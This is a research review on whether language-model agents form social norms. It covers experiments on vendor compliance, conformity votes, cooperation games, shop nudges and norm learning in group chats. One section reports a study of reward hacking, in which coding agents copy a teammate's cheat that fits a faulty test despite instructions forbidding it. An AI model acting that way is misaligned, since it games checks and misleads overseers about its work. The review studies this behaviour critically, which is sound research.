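| Model | No remark | Fined peer | Escaped peer | Compliant peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50% | 100% | 6% | 67% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 92% | 4% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 80% | 16% | 28% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 16% | 24% | 4% | 62% |
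| Average of all twelve | 45% | 80% | 30% | 71% |

Each model's percentage comes from at most 25 trials, so its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 20 points wide. News of an escaped peer lowered compliance significantly in only two models, Nemotron and Grok. Grok's compliance in the table was already close to zero without the news, but when the prompt mentioned no fine, the news lowered it from 60 to 8 percent.

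The office that was fined and the one that escaped both bought from an uncertified vendor. If agents simply copied others' conduct, both remarks would lower compliance. The 50-point gap between them must come from what happened to the office afterwards, or from the legal department's comment.

Learning that someone else was fined also raises the penalty an agent should expect. The cheapest certified vendor costs $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Okamoto and colleagues treat an "unlikely" audit as a 20 percent chance, so the expected fine is 0.2 × $2,400, or $480, which is less than the agent saves by breaking the rule. Suppose the agent hears about Austin and now puts the chance of an audit at 60 percent and the fine at $4,800. The expected fine is then $2,880, which makes the certified vendor cheaper. An agent that cares only about money would switch, whatever it believes about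 what others do or approve of.

The compliant-peer remark is cleaner than the remark about a fine because nobody pays a penalty. It still mentions an audit, which may make audits seem more likely, and it combines information about conduct (Austin followed the rule) with information about approval (the legal department was happy). GLM's results suggest the remark does more than raise the expected penalty. Hearing about a fine barely changed GLM's compliance, but hearing about a compliant office raised it from 16 to 62 percent.

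In other versions, the agent's instructions included background about opinion or practice outside the company. When no fine was mentioned, average compliance across the twelve models was as follows.

| Background in the instructions | Expectation it mainly changes | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation alone | Neither | 69% |
| A few competitors now require certified suppliers | Empirical | 80% |
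| A newspaper named companies that don't use them | Normative | 92% |
| Local community groups criticise such companies | Normative | 94% |

The community version comes closest to changing only normative expectations. It describes what people think companies ought to do, without mentioning an audit or a fine. It does imply a risk of public criticism, but Bicchieri's definition allows for people who comply partly because they want to avoid reproach. The newspaper version is further from changing only normative expectations because the public relations department also asks staff "to be thoughtful about it", which is close to an instruction.

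The community version had a larger effect than the one about competitors, but this doesn't establish that approval mattered more than conduct, because the wording was unequal. In the competitor version, only "a few" competitors had changed their practice, and the prompt added that the standard was "not mandatory for us". Okamoto and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether these passages replaced the regulation or accompanied it. Under the community version, Grok complied every time with no fine but only 68 percent of the time with a small one, so the prompt probably still included the text about fines. If so, the table compares the regulation alone with the regulation plus outside opinion.

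The "others" in these messages are colleagues, competitors and local residents, not AI agents, so the messages may change what the agent expects of people without changing what it expects of other agents.

### Votes with no right answer

An agent may follow others because it thinks they know better or because it wants to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) separates these motives by using votes with no right answer, such as whether a meeting of 20 people should display a banana or an apple in a room. The researchers gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that other participants preferred the other. They then varied a sentence about the situation and ran each version 120 times on six models.

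| Sentence varied | What it changes | Models that followed the others more often |
|---|---|---|
| The ballot is named, not secret | Whether others will see the vote | 4 of 6 |
| The vote will count in a performance review, not be left out of it | Whether the vote has consequences for the voter | 5 of 6 |
| The others are regular colleagues, not strangers | The voter's past and future relationship with them | 4 of 6 |
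| The others have inspected the room, not stayed away from it | How much they know | 5 of 6 |

None of these sentences changed Llama 3.1 8B's behavior. The named ballot alone did not change GPT-5.1's behavior either, but GPT-5.1 followed the others more often when the prompt also mentioned a performance review or a continuing relationship.

Comparing named and secret ballots is the most useful test here because the other participants state the same preferences in both. The model's expectations of what others will do should therefore stay the same, while the prospect of being judged changes. Bicchieri and Chavez similarly varied what responders knew about the coin. But nobody in the meeting thinks that participants *ought* to vote with the majority, and a group might just as well expect everyone to vote honestly. The experiment therefore shows that most of these models conform more when others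 can see their votes, but it doesn't identify a rule that the models believe others want them to follow.

The performance review is harder to interpret. The prompt leaves out who will review the vote and what would count as a good vote, so a model could infer that the question has a right answer after all. The sentence about inspecting the room gives a clear reason to trust the others, who have seen the wall colour and the lighting.

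Bito and colleagues distinguish "informational" conformity, which is following people who are better informed, from "normative" conformity, which is following people to gain acceptance. Psychologists introduced this distinction in the 1950s. "Normative" is broader here than in "normative expectation", because someone can want to be liked without believing that any rule applies.

They also looked for the distinction inside Llama 3.1 70B. Just before the model produced its answer, they recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes. For each layer they calculated

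difference = activations with the sentence − activations without it

They did this once for the named ballot and once for the better-informed peers, then compared the directions of the two differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below 0 in roughly the first 25 layers and rose sharply in the last five, where the model was about to give the same answer in both cases.

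This is weak evidence of two separate motives. One sentence is about ballots and the other is about walls and lighting, so they should produce different activations in any model that distinguishes the two topics. A better test would include several wordings of each sentence and sentences unrelated to conformity. An even more informative test would add the "named ballot" difference to the model's activations during a secret ballot. If the model then followed the others more often, the difference would be part of what causes it to follow them.

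A further experiment gave the six models a record of earlier meetings in which participants had backed a particular speaker. Four of the models then followed that speaker more often than someone who did not appear in the record. Three models also followed a stranger more often when the stranger's shirt was the same colour as the speaker's. Shirt colour reveals nothing about what people do or approve of, so models that seem to respond to others may sometimes just be responding to whatever the prompt makes prominent.

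### A teammate's cheat

Software agents often work in teams and can read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that used this setting to study cheating. Each agent received a programming task with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected. It could instead submit correct code, which failed that test, or report the task.

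Most agents could open a file of their teammates' previous submissions. In teams built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 94 percent of agents who saw a cheat labelled "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials where a teammate's accepted cheat was visible. Its behaviour did not depend on its teammates' conduct, as if it followed a moral rule or obeyed its instructions.

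The label on a teammate's cheat affected how often agents cheated, but most still copied a cheat that the file labelled "rejected". Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats cheated too.

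These results resemble those of Bicchieri and Xiao, whose dictators followed what others did when it conflicted with what others approved of. But the labels here are a poor measure of approval. In most of the experiments, they imitated an automatic check that accepted any code that passed the visible tests. That check also rejected honest code, since correct code fails the faulty test, so an agent can infer little from "rejected" about whether its teammates think cheating is wrong. The AI reviewer's verdicts are closer to disapproval, and only 34 percent of agents copied cheats with those verdicts, though the experiments differed in other ways.

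A cheat in the file also shows the agent how to cheat. Vaid tested this by giving lone agents an unattributed working cheat. This raised cheating from 4 to 12 of 60 agents, and attributing the code to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. In another comparison, all 84 agents copied a cheat labelled as a teammate's accepted work, but 72 of 84 also copied the same code when it was labelled as their own earlier attempt. Most of the copying in that experiment would evidently have happened without a teammate.

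Seeing honest teammates fail can lead agents to cheat. When agents saw a file in which six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty file. Nobody in the file had cheated, so the agents had learned only that honest work failed.

The team chat gives better evidence about approval. After seeing an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 18 of 84 did. An endorsement from the cheater made almost no difference: 53 of 84 cheated. In teams where one of six teammates had cheated, the number of agents who copied the cheat fell from 61 of 80 with no warning to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

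Disapproval from teammates can thus outweigh a teammate's conduct, but it had much less effect once the cheat had been officially accepted. After the same warning, 82 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat and 20 percent copied an unlabelled one. The objection to an accepted cheat conflicted with the official verdict as well as with another teammate's conduct.

The warnings also remind agents of the rule and tell them that the test is wrong, so some of their effect may come from these facts rather than from the disapproval they mention. A neutral note that the test was faulty, which did not mention anyone's disapproval, lowered GPT-4.1's copying of an accepted cheat from 86 to 44 percent.

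Vaid also placed a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On one problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The influence of neighbours evidently depends heavily on the task.

### Agents whose cooperation barely changes

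*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that agents' cooperation doesn't change when others behave differently. It should change if it depends on what agents expect of others. In the paper's game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy whatever the players have kept. An equal share of the 120 units is 20 per player.

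Groups of copies of one model contributed about the same amount whether the risk of catastrophe was 10 or 90 percent. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero, so the money protected nothing. The researchers also put a single model in a group with five scripted players, which behaved the same way in every round. The table shows each model's average total contribution.

| Model | With five copies of itself | With five players who give nothing | With five players who always give 4 |
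|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions across games with fixed partners, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 percent. "Without adaptation" therefore fairly describes how the models treated risk, but not how they treated partners.

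Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave less to both scripted groups than they did among copies of themselves. A player who wants to cooperate with cooperators would give most to the generous group, so these models were not simply matching what others did. Giving less may be sensible, because the scripted players also affect whether a contribution is useful. The sixth player cannot reach the target alone if the other five give nothing, and is not needed if they always give 4. An agent that stops contributing in either case may be responding to the state of the pool rather than to a belief about what others do.

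The game therefore combines an empirical expectation with a change in incentives, much as news of the fined office did. It gives no information about approval, apart from the statement in the original prompt that the group "must" reach the target.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports something similar for the ordinary public goods game, using versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5. People in the comparison data reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models raised theirs by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens, depending on model size. Teo concludes that a model picks a strategy suited to the type of game and doesn't revise its beliefs about others as the game goes on.

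But the same draft contains the cleanest manipulation of an empirical expectation in this section. Teo told each model the average contribution of the other players, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2, and asked for its own contribution 20 times at each step. When the others' average rose by one token, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, depending on the temperature setting. The increase was 0.25 to 0.34 tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.12 to 0.23 for one with 1.5 billion. People who cooperate conditionally typically raise their contributions by 0.5 to 0.7 tokens.

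These findings are compatible. Suppose every player gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times what they expect the others to give on average. If they all expect 10, they all give 4 + 6 = 10. Their expectations are correct, so they have no reason to change them, and contributions stay flat even though every player is conditioning on the others. If they had all expected 15, they would give 13. Expecting 13 in the next round, they would give 11.8, and so on down towards 10. A decline like the human one therefore requires players to expect more than the others give. Copies of one model may predict one another accurately from the start, so flat contributions among them are weak evidence that agents ignore others.

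The 32-billion-parameter model's response could still have a simpler cause, because a number in the prompt may pull the model's answer towards that number even if the model treats it as irrelevant. One test would be to give the model an unrelated number between 0 and 20, such as the others' average age in a game for children. Teo also tested only Qwen 2.5, which is an old model family.

### Ratings in an online shop

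Agents that operate a web browser for a user can see messages about other people on a web page instead of in their instructions. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 such agents, built on six models, to a simulated grocery shop to buy six products for a meal with friends. Each product came in two versions. In one condition, the shop marked one version as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. In another, it preselected one version.

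The researchers varied which version they promoted, so agents with no nudge should have chosen the promoted one half the time, and they did. When the promoted version had the satisfaction label, agents chose it 96 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 98 percent with it. When it was preselected, they chose it 92 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 86 percent with it.

Halimeh and colleagues describe the satisfaction label as social influence, but it reports how much previous customers liked the product, not what most customers buy or what anyone thinks people ought to buy. A shopper choosing between two similar cartons of milk for someone else has good reason to use that information, and an agent that reasons for longer should use it more consistently. The result shows how easily a label can steer these agents, but little about norms. A message such as "most customers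 choose the organic milk", shown alongside equal satisfaction scores, would come closer to changing an empirical expectation. Adding "most customers think people should" would introduce a normative one.

### Expectation, hint or instruction

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that an agent may treat a sentence about others as an instruction, or as a hint about the answer someone wants. People in a laboratory sometimes do this too, but developers train models to work out what a user wants and provide it. If an employee asks about toner and then mentions that the Austin office saved $2,400, the employee presumably wants to save that much too. An agent could comply with that implied request without forming any expectation about how offices generally behave.

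*Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) has the best control for the possibility that agents take any mention of selfishness as a cue to be selfish. Its agents decided whether to give money to a partner. In the main model, a report that this partner had previously kept a donation stopped the giving entirely, but the same report about a third person had no detectable effect. A general cue to be selfish should have reduced giving in both cases. The effect of the report about the partner persisted across five rewordings and appeared in five of the six models tested.

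This control rules out a response to the general tone of a message, but an agent may still take a report about its current partner as a hint about how to treat that partner, because the report is relevant to the decision. The experiment also concerns one individual's reputation, whereas a norm depends on what a group does and approves of. The corresponding control for a norm would attribute the same conduct and opinions to a group with no connection to the agent.

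In one of Vaid's other controls, a heading stated that the file of submissions was for information only. GPT-4.1 still copied the cheat 80 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent without the heading. The small difference could mean either that the agents had never treated the file as an instruction or that they paid little attention to the heading.

Another test supports the idea that agents were responding to permission. Among lone agents, who had no teammates to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team file cheated when not told this. The agents' written reasoning is also consistent with permission. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable", but this could equally describe a normative expectation, depending on who the agent thought had deemed it acceptable.

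Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. He trained a probe, a simple detector applied to the model's activations, to recognise prompts that explicitly allowed cheating. On a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that it may cheat, an agent that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and one that saw the same cheat without the label scored 0.35. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.36 to 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.47, overlap considerably, so it is unclear how much the label added. The intermediate scores suggest that a teammate's cheat resembles permission in some respects, but they can't show that permission caused the cheating.

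Permission differs from a normative expectation mainly in that it comes from someone with authority over the task, such as the user or the system's operator, rather than from members of one's group. The two would predict different behaviour if teammates approved of a shortcut that the operator had just forbidden, or objected to one that the operator allowed. Vaid's chat warnings come close to the second case when the system has accepted the cheat, and most agents then followed the system rather than the warnings.

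This objection should be taken seriously because plain instructions can have strong effects. In the shared-pool game, Huynh and colleagues added a sentence telling players that only their own final payoff mattered to them. At zero risk, Claude Haiku's average contribution fell from 18.0 to 0.3 units and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Both models' contributions had changed far less when the risk rose from 10 to 90 percent. If a sentence about others acts as an instruction, it could easily produce effects as large as those in the purchasing experiment.

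Asking agents what they expect, as Bicchieri and Xiao asked their dictators, would help to separate these explanations. Okamoto and colleagues, Bito and colleagues, and Vaid do not report doing this. If a message changed an agent's behavior but not its predictions about others, it would be better to call the message a hint or an instruction.

### The missing combination

The table gives the closest example in these studies to each cell of the two-by-two design.

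| | Others think one should follow the rule | Others think one needn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Others follow the rule** | The Austin office complied, and the legal department was happy | No example |
| **Others break the rule** | A teammate cheated, and an honest teammate objected | A teammate cheated, and the system accepted it |

The examples come from different tasks, so comparing them cannot measure an interaction. Most also have the flaws described above, such as using an audit or an automatic label in place of the group's opinion. The message about competitors is closest to the empty cell, because the competitors use certified suppliers although the standard is "not mandatory for us". But that phrase concerns what the company is obliged to do, not what the competitors think it ought to do.

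Only the empty cell would distinguish a social norm from a descriptive norm, because agents following either kind would behave the same way in the other three cells.

A version of the purchasing task could fill all four. The researcher would remove the audits, the fines and the legal department's comments, then give each agent a combination of two facts about other purchasing agents in the company:

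- Nine in ten of them chose a certified vendor last month, or one in ten did.
- Nine in ten of them said that an agent should choose one, or one in ten did.

Both facts could appear in a shared log that the agent opens for itself. This would look less like a request than if the employee mentioned them. A control group would read the same log, but about agents at an unrelated company. After choosing, some agents would predict what the others in their own company will do and approve of.

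Wu and Xiao found that their agents took population size into account when a report gave a percentage, but not detectably when it gave only a count, so all the messages should use the same format. They also found that one commercial model's rate of giving when it received no information rose from about 60 to 93 percent within days, although the model's name had not changed. Researchers should therefore run all four combinations at the same time.

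The experiment would also need far more than the 25 trials per cell that Okamoto and colleagues used. In the previous section's invented example, 25 subjects per group gave a margin of error of 34 percentage points for the interaction. Even if trials were independent, getting the margin below 9 points would take about 400 trials per cell, spread over several models and wordings.

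## Whether models hold the expectations that make up a norm

The experiments described so far can be combined into an argument that language-model agents have social norms in the same sense as people do:

1. A social norm consists of conditional preferences, together with expectations about what others do and what they think one ought to do.
2. A model's answers about others express its expectations.
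3. When those expectations change, its conduct changes too.
4. The expectations concern a group that the model belongs to.

If the second premise is true but the third and fourth are false, models have views about norms but no norms of their own. The first premise is a definition, and some researchers reject it. The other three are empirical, and the evidence is weakest for the fourth.

### Preferences or patterns

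Bicchieri builds norms out of individual preferences and beliefs, whereas Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, start from society. They propose that people mostly act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. On this view, someone entering a library works out what "a person such as I" does there and does it, without comparing how much they would enjoy silence or conversation. They object to accounts in which a researcher has to choose numbers for how much people value each outcome, such as Bicchieri's *k*, which represents a person's sensitivity to a norm.

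In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define a sanction as any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval. They call a behaviour normative if a widespread and customary pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative.

The two accounts often predict the same behaviour. Suppose a woman always joins the end of the queue at her bus stop. Bicchieri would say that she prefers to queue as long as others queue and think she should too. Leibo and colleagues would say that she queues because that is what people like her do at bus stops. Both would expect her to stop if everyone began crowding around the door. By "preference", Bicchieri means only a disposition to choose, so a person who completes the pattern differently after learning that others have stopped queuing has a conditional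 preference. Pattern completion could be how people come to have such preferences, in which case the first premise still stands.

If Leibo and colleagues are right about people, we have no reason to deny that a model can follow norms just because it works by predicting text. But they assume that the human brain contains something like a language model, so their theory can't be evidence that people and models are alike in this respect.

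### Who has the expectation

Suppose an agent shares a computing budget with another agent and writes that keeping the spare hours "would be frowned upon". At least three things could explain this sentence:

- **The model knows what people expect.** It has learned that people disapprove of hoarding, just as the models in Strimling and colleagues' study had learned how Americans rate reading in church.
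- **A character has the expectation.** The prompt describes the agent as a considerate colleague, and this is what such a colleague would write. Without the description, the model might write something else.
- **The agent has the expectation as a party to the interaction.** It expects this particular partner to object if it keeps these hours, and that affects whether it releases them.

The argument depends on the last of these three cases. The sentence is the same in all three, so to tell them apart, researchers have to look at what else changes when the sentence does.

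Playing a character seems to change what a model writes more than what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an invisible "aether". They trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, and scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

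Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the score of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended these beliefs just 14 percent of the time when challenged. A more thorough method of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62 percent of the time. Depending on the training, a character's beliefs can become more like the model's own. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly detect something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. They also tested only beliefs about the world, not beliefs about what other people expect.

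An expectation that an agent forms during an interaction would belong to one running copy of the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about each of 30 cases five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Copies of one model can therefore form different beliefs about the same facts, so they could also expect different things of the same partner.

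### Doing the work of a belief

On a functional view, a state is a belief because of the role it plays in what its holder says and does. If I believe it will rain, I will say so when asked, take an umbrella and turn down a bet on sunshine. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view to language agents that store sentences in a memory. The paper argues that it is hard to deny that these agents have beliefs and desires, because the stored sentences have meanings and directly affect what the agents do.

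Smolin and Wilder tested whether models' answers fit together in this way. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, they asked for 16 answers in separate prompts, including a probability, a plain decision and several decisions with stated costs or payoffs.

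Some of these prompts described the same decision in different words. A model might be told to test a patient if the chance of disease is above 20 percent, told that missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary test, or offered a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not. A model should answer yes to all three if it puts the chance of disease at 30 percent, and no if it puts the chance at 10 percent.

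The researchers inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Asking these models for a probability worked almost as well as inferring the number from all their other answers. Weaker models were less consistent and often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was described as a bet.

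The strongest sceptical reply is that predicting human text could explain all of this. People who write that rain is likely also tend to write about taking umbrellas, so a system that predicts human text well enough will produce statements and decisions that agree. They will agree more as its predictions improve. Smolin and Wilder found this improvement, and they concede that a sceptic could accept their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

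The sceptic then has to explain what the models lack that a belief requires. The 16 prompts were separate, so a model could not keep its answers consistent by rereading them. Something in how it processes each case must lead to similar conclusions whatever the question, and that is most of what we need from a belief to predict someone's behaviour. So the functional case seems stronger for capable models' beliefs about patients and werewolves. But nobody seems to have run this test on normative expectations. It would require asking an agent how likely its partner is to object to an action, offering it bets on whether the partner will object, and seeing whether it asks permission before acting.

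### Recalling how the experiment ends

A narrower version of the sceptical case is that models were trained on descriptions of the experiments they take part in. The best-known dispute about this concerns *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). In its "naming game", 24 agents ran the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents saw only their own last five interactions. With each of the four models tested, groups eventually settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. They settled on some letters more often than others, even when their agents showed no preference at the start.

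Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game's instructions to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game in which a player should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore have been reproducing published results instead of forming a convention.

The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that knowing that players converge doesn't tell an agent which letter to choose. If every pair repeated its first success, different pairs would also get stuck on different letters. In the original experiments, a small group of agents that always chose a new letter could overturn an established one. Agents following a remembered script would have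 resisted that change.

This is a good answer to the claim that the agents were only recalling results, but not to the broader objection that they were continuing the pattern in their recent history. The reply also reports a result that counts against crediting these agents with expectations about a group. The prompt never mentioned a population, and when the team asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, every answer was one player.

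### The common and the required

The third premise has some support from the previous section, where agents often changed their behaviour after reading about others. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) also found that simulated agents' cooperation depended on what their neighbours had just done, as people's does, although the agents' rule for responding to neighbours was measurably different from people's.

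But for there to be a norm, agents must respond to what the group demands, not just to what its members do. Someone starting a new job may notice that everyone locks their screen and that one colleague wears a bow tie. They will probably realise that only locking the screen is expected of them.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make this distinction. A newcomer joined two established agents to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The established agents followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a star symbol or starting every message with the invented word "gramblix". If the newcomer broke the rule, they replied only "No response." Nobody told the newcomer the rule, but it had a reason to learn it, because seeing the others' reasoning made its own answers more accurate. The study used 48 rules, most of them unlikely to appear as norms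 in any training text.

Newcomers with nothing but a memory of their last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the rules. Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that edited the newcomer's messages before they were sent, in one of four ways:

| Editing method | What the editor works from |
|---|---|
| Direct edit | Conversations between established agents, whose style it imitates |
| Infer and edit | Conversations between established agents, from which it first writes down a rule |
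| Contrast | Successful conversations and ones in which the newcomer was refused |
| Theory of mind | The same contrast, plus estimates of what each established agent believes the rule to be |

Direct editing worked best, with about 61 percent compliance, even though it never involves stating a rule. So an agent can comply with a norm fairly often without any explicit idea of what the group requires.

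In a second experiment, the established agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. Editors that followed the real rule better also tended to copy more of these habits. In one group, the only rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the theory-of-mind editor concluded that messages also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

Copying everything is sensible when it has no downside and the newcomer can't tell which behaviour matters. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Most newcomers became worse at both following the rule and answering the questions, instead of dropping the habits and keeping the rule. With Gemma 4 31B, the best editing model, both measures fell by more than half. Young children do better in comparable studies, where they copy fewer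 pointless actions once copying has a downside.

Two of the four methods don't justify Wynn and colleagues' conclusion that current models imitate behaviour without recognising what a group enforces. In direct editing, models that copied a habit were following their instructions, which were to make the message consistent with the patterns in the conversations. The infer-and-edit method used only conversations between established agents, which contain no refusals and so can't show which behaviours lead to a refusal.

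The other two methods are a fairer test because their editors saw when the newcomer was refused. These editors copied fewer habits, but they still copied some, which is reasonable evidence that these models don't properly distinguish empirical from normative expectations. The result with the word limit is less clear, since conversations full of sonnets may also make a rule harder to find. The newcomer was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and most of the editing models were small too.

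Larger models seem better at learning norms from other people's reactions. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) put six models in simulated group chats with hidden norms, such as responding to bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy. When others objected to a breach, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or otherwise backed down 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for Mistral Medium 3.1. An apology doesn't show that an agent will behave differently, but the researchers also counted later breaches. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro breached a norm less often after seeing more examples of it. The four open-weight models showed no such pattern.

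Jacniacki and Bilski did not include harmless habits for the models to ignore, so nobody yet knows whether the leading models would pass Wynn and colleagues' test. The evidence so far supports the third premise well if it means that agents respond to others, but much less if it means that they respond to what others require.

### A definition without psychology

The fourth premise raises the question of what it means for a model to belong to a group. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) offers a useful answer. It adapts an approach from research on animals and defines norms without mentioning beliefs or preferences. Anagnou and Salge argue that researchers who look only for human psychology will find norms in machines only where machines happen to work as people do.

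They propose three tests for any group of agents:

1. **Regularity.** Does behaviour become more uniform across the group?
2. **Social maintenance.** If the agents lose their means of rewarding or punishing one another, does the regularity disappear? If it persists, it still counts provided that the same group maintained it earlier.
3. **Multiple equilibria.** If the group starts again many times under similar conditions, does it settle on different behaviour in different runs?

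Animals that all drink from the only pool in a dry landscape pass the first test but fail the second, because the landscape explains their behaviour. Financial firms that race to trade faster than their rivals fail the third, because the competition that drives them always pushes towards the highest possible speed. Driving on one side of the road passes all three, since some countries chose the left and others the right.

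Social maintenance requires each agent to have a stake, meaning something it acts as if it cares about, that other agents can affect. In practice, then, the fourth premise means that an agent belongs to a group if its members can affect one another's stakes. A model that predicts Americans' ratings is not a member of the American public in this sense. An agent working for a user may well form a group with that user, who can correct or replace it and may judge it by standards different from those applied to people.

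### Where a model's stakes come from

A model can have two kinds of stake. An experimenter-supplied stake, which Anagnou and Salge call a context-level stake, exists only because the prompt states it. The 100 points in the naming game are one example, and the $5 promised for matching appropriateness ratings would be another. An emulated stake is a tendency to act as if something mattered, which the model learned in training and brings to every prompt. For example, a model that tries to please users without being offered a reward has an emulated stake in their approval.

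In most of these experiments, the prompt supplies the material payoffs in Bicchieri's formula. It usually doesn't supply *k*, the sensitivity to a norm, so if a model has any, it must be an emulated stake. Experiments that state a goal and a payoff for every action therefore reveal little about *k*. Even studies without explicit rewards can supply much of an agent's motivation. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents developed norms for harvesting a shared resource, but the researchers had started them off as either altruistic or selfish.

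To find emulated stakes, Anagnou and Salge recommend comparing vague instructions, such as "get a good deal", with explicit payoffs. They cite a study in which models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models preferred the model-written descriptions more often than human judges did, although the prompt gave them no reason to.

### Two verdicts

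Anagnou and Salge apply their tests to the naming game and to *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which adapts Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s. Asch found that people sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room had given it. Zhu and colleagues asked models questions they had answered correctly on their own, this time with other participants' wrong answers listed in the prompt.

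Models often switched to the wrong answer, and they switched more often when more participants agreed on it. Adding participants had little effect when their answers differed. Training models to follow instructions reduced conformity sharply in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2.

Anagnou and Salge conclude that the models had an emulated stake in agreeing with others, but not a norm. The prompt didn't tell them to agree, and the effect of later training suggests that the tendency came from the original training text. But the other participants were only lines in a prompt, so they could not maintain a norm by reacting to the models' answers. Human communities had maintained the habit of conforming, and the models copied it from their writing. Bito and colleagues' experiment with votes on fruit has the same limitation, because the coworkers who might see the ballot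 did not exist.

Anagnou and Salge reach the opposite conclusion about the naming game. They count the result as a norm because agents in each group settled on one letter, agents could raise or lower one another's scores, and different groups settled on different letters. However, the norm is based on a stake that the experimenters supplied.

This conclusion depends on group size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), agents chose between two words instead of ten letters. To study very large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63 percent of the time in the smallest groups shown and every time in the largest.

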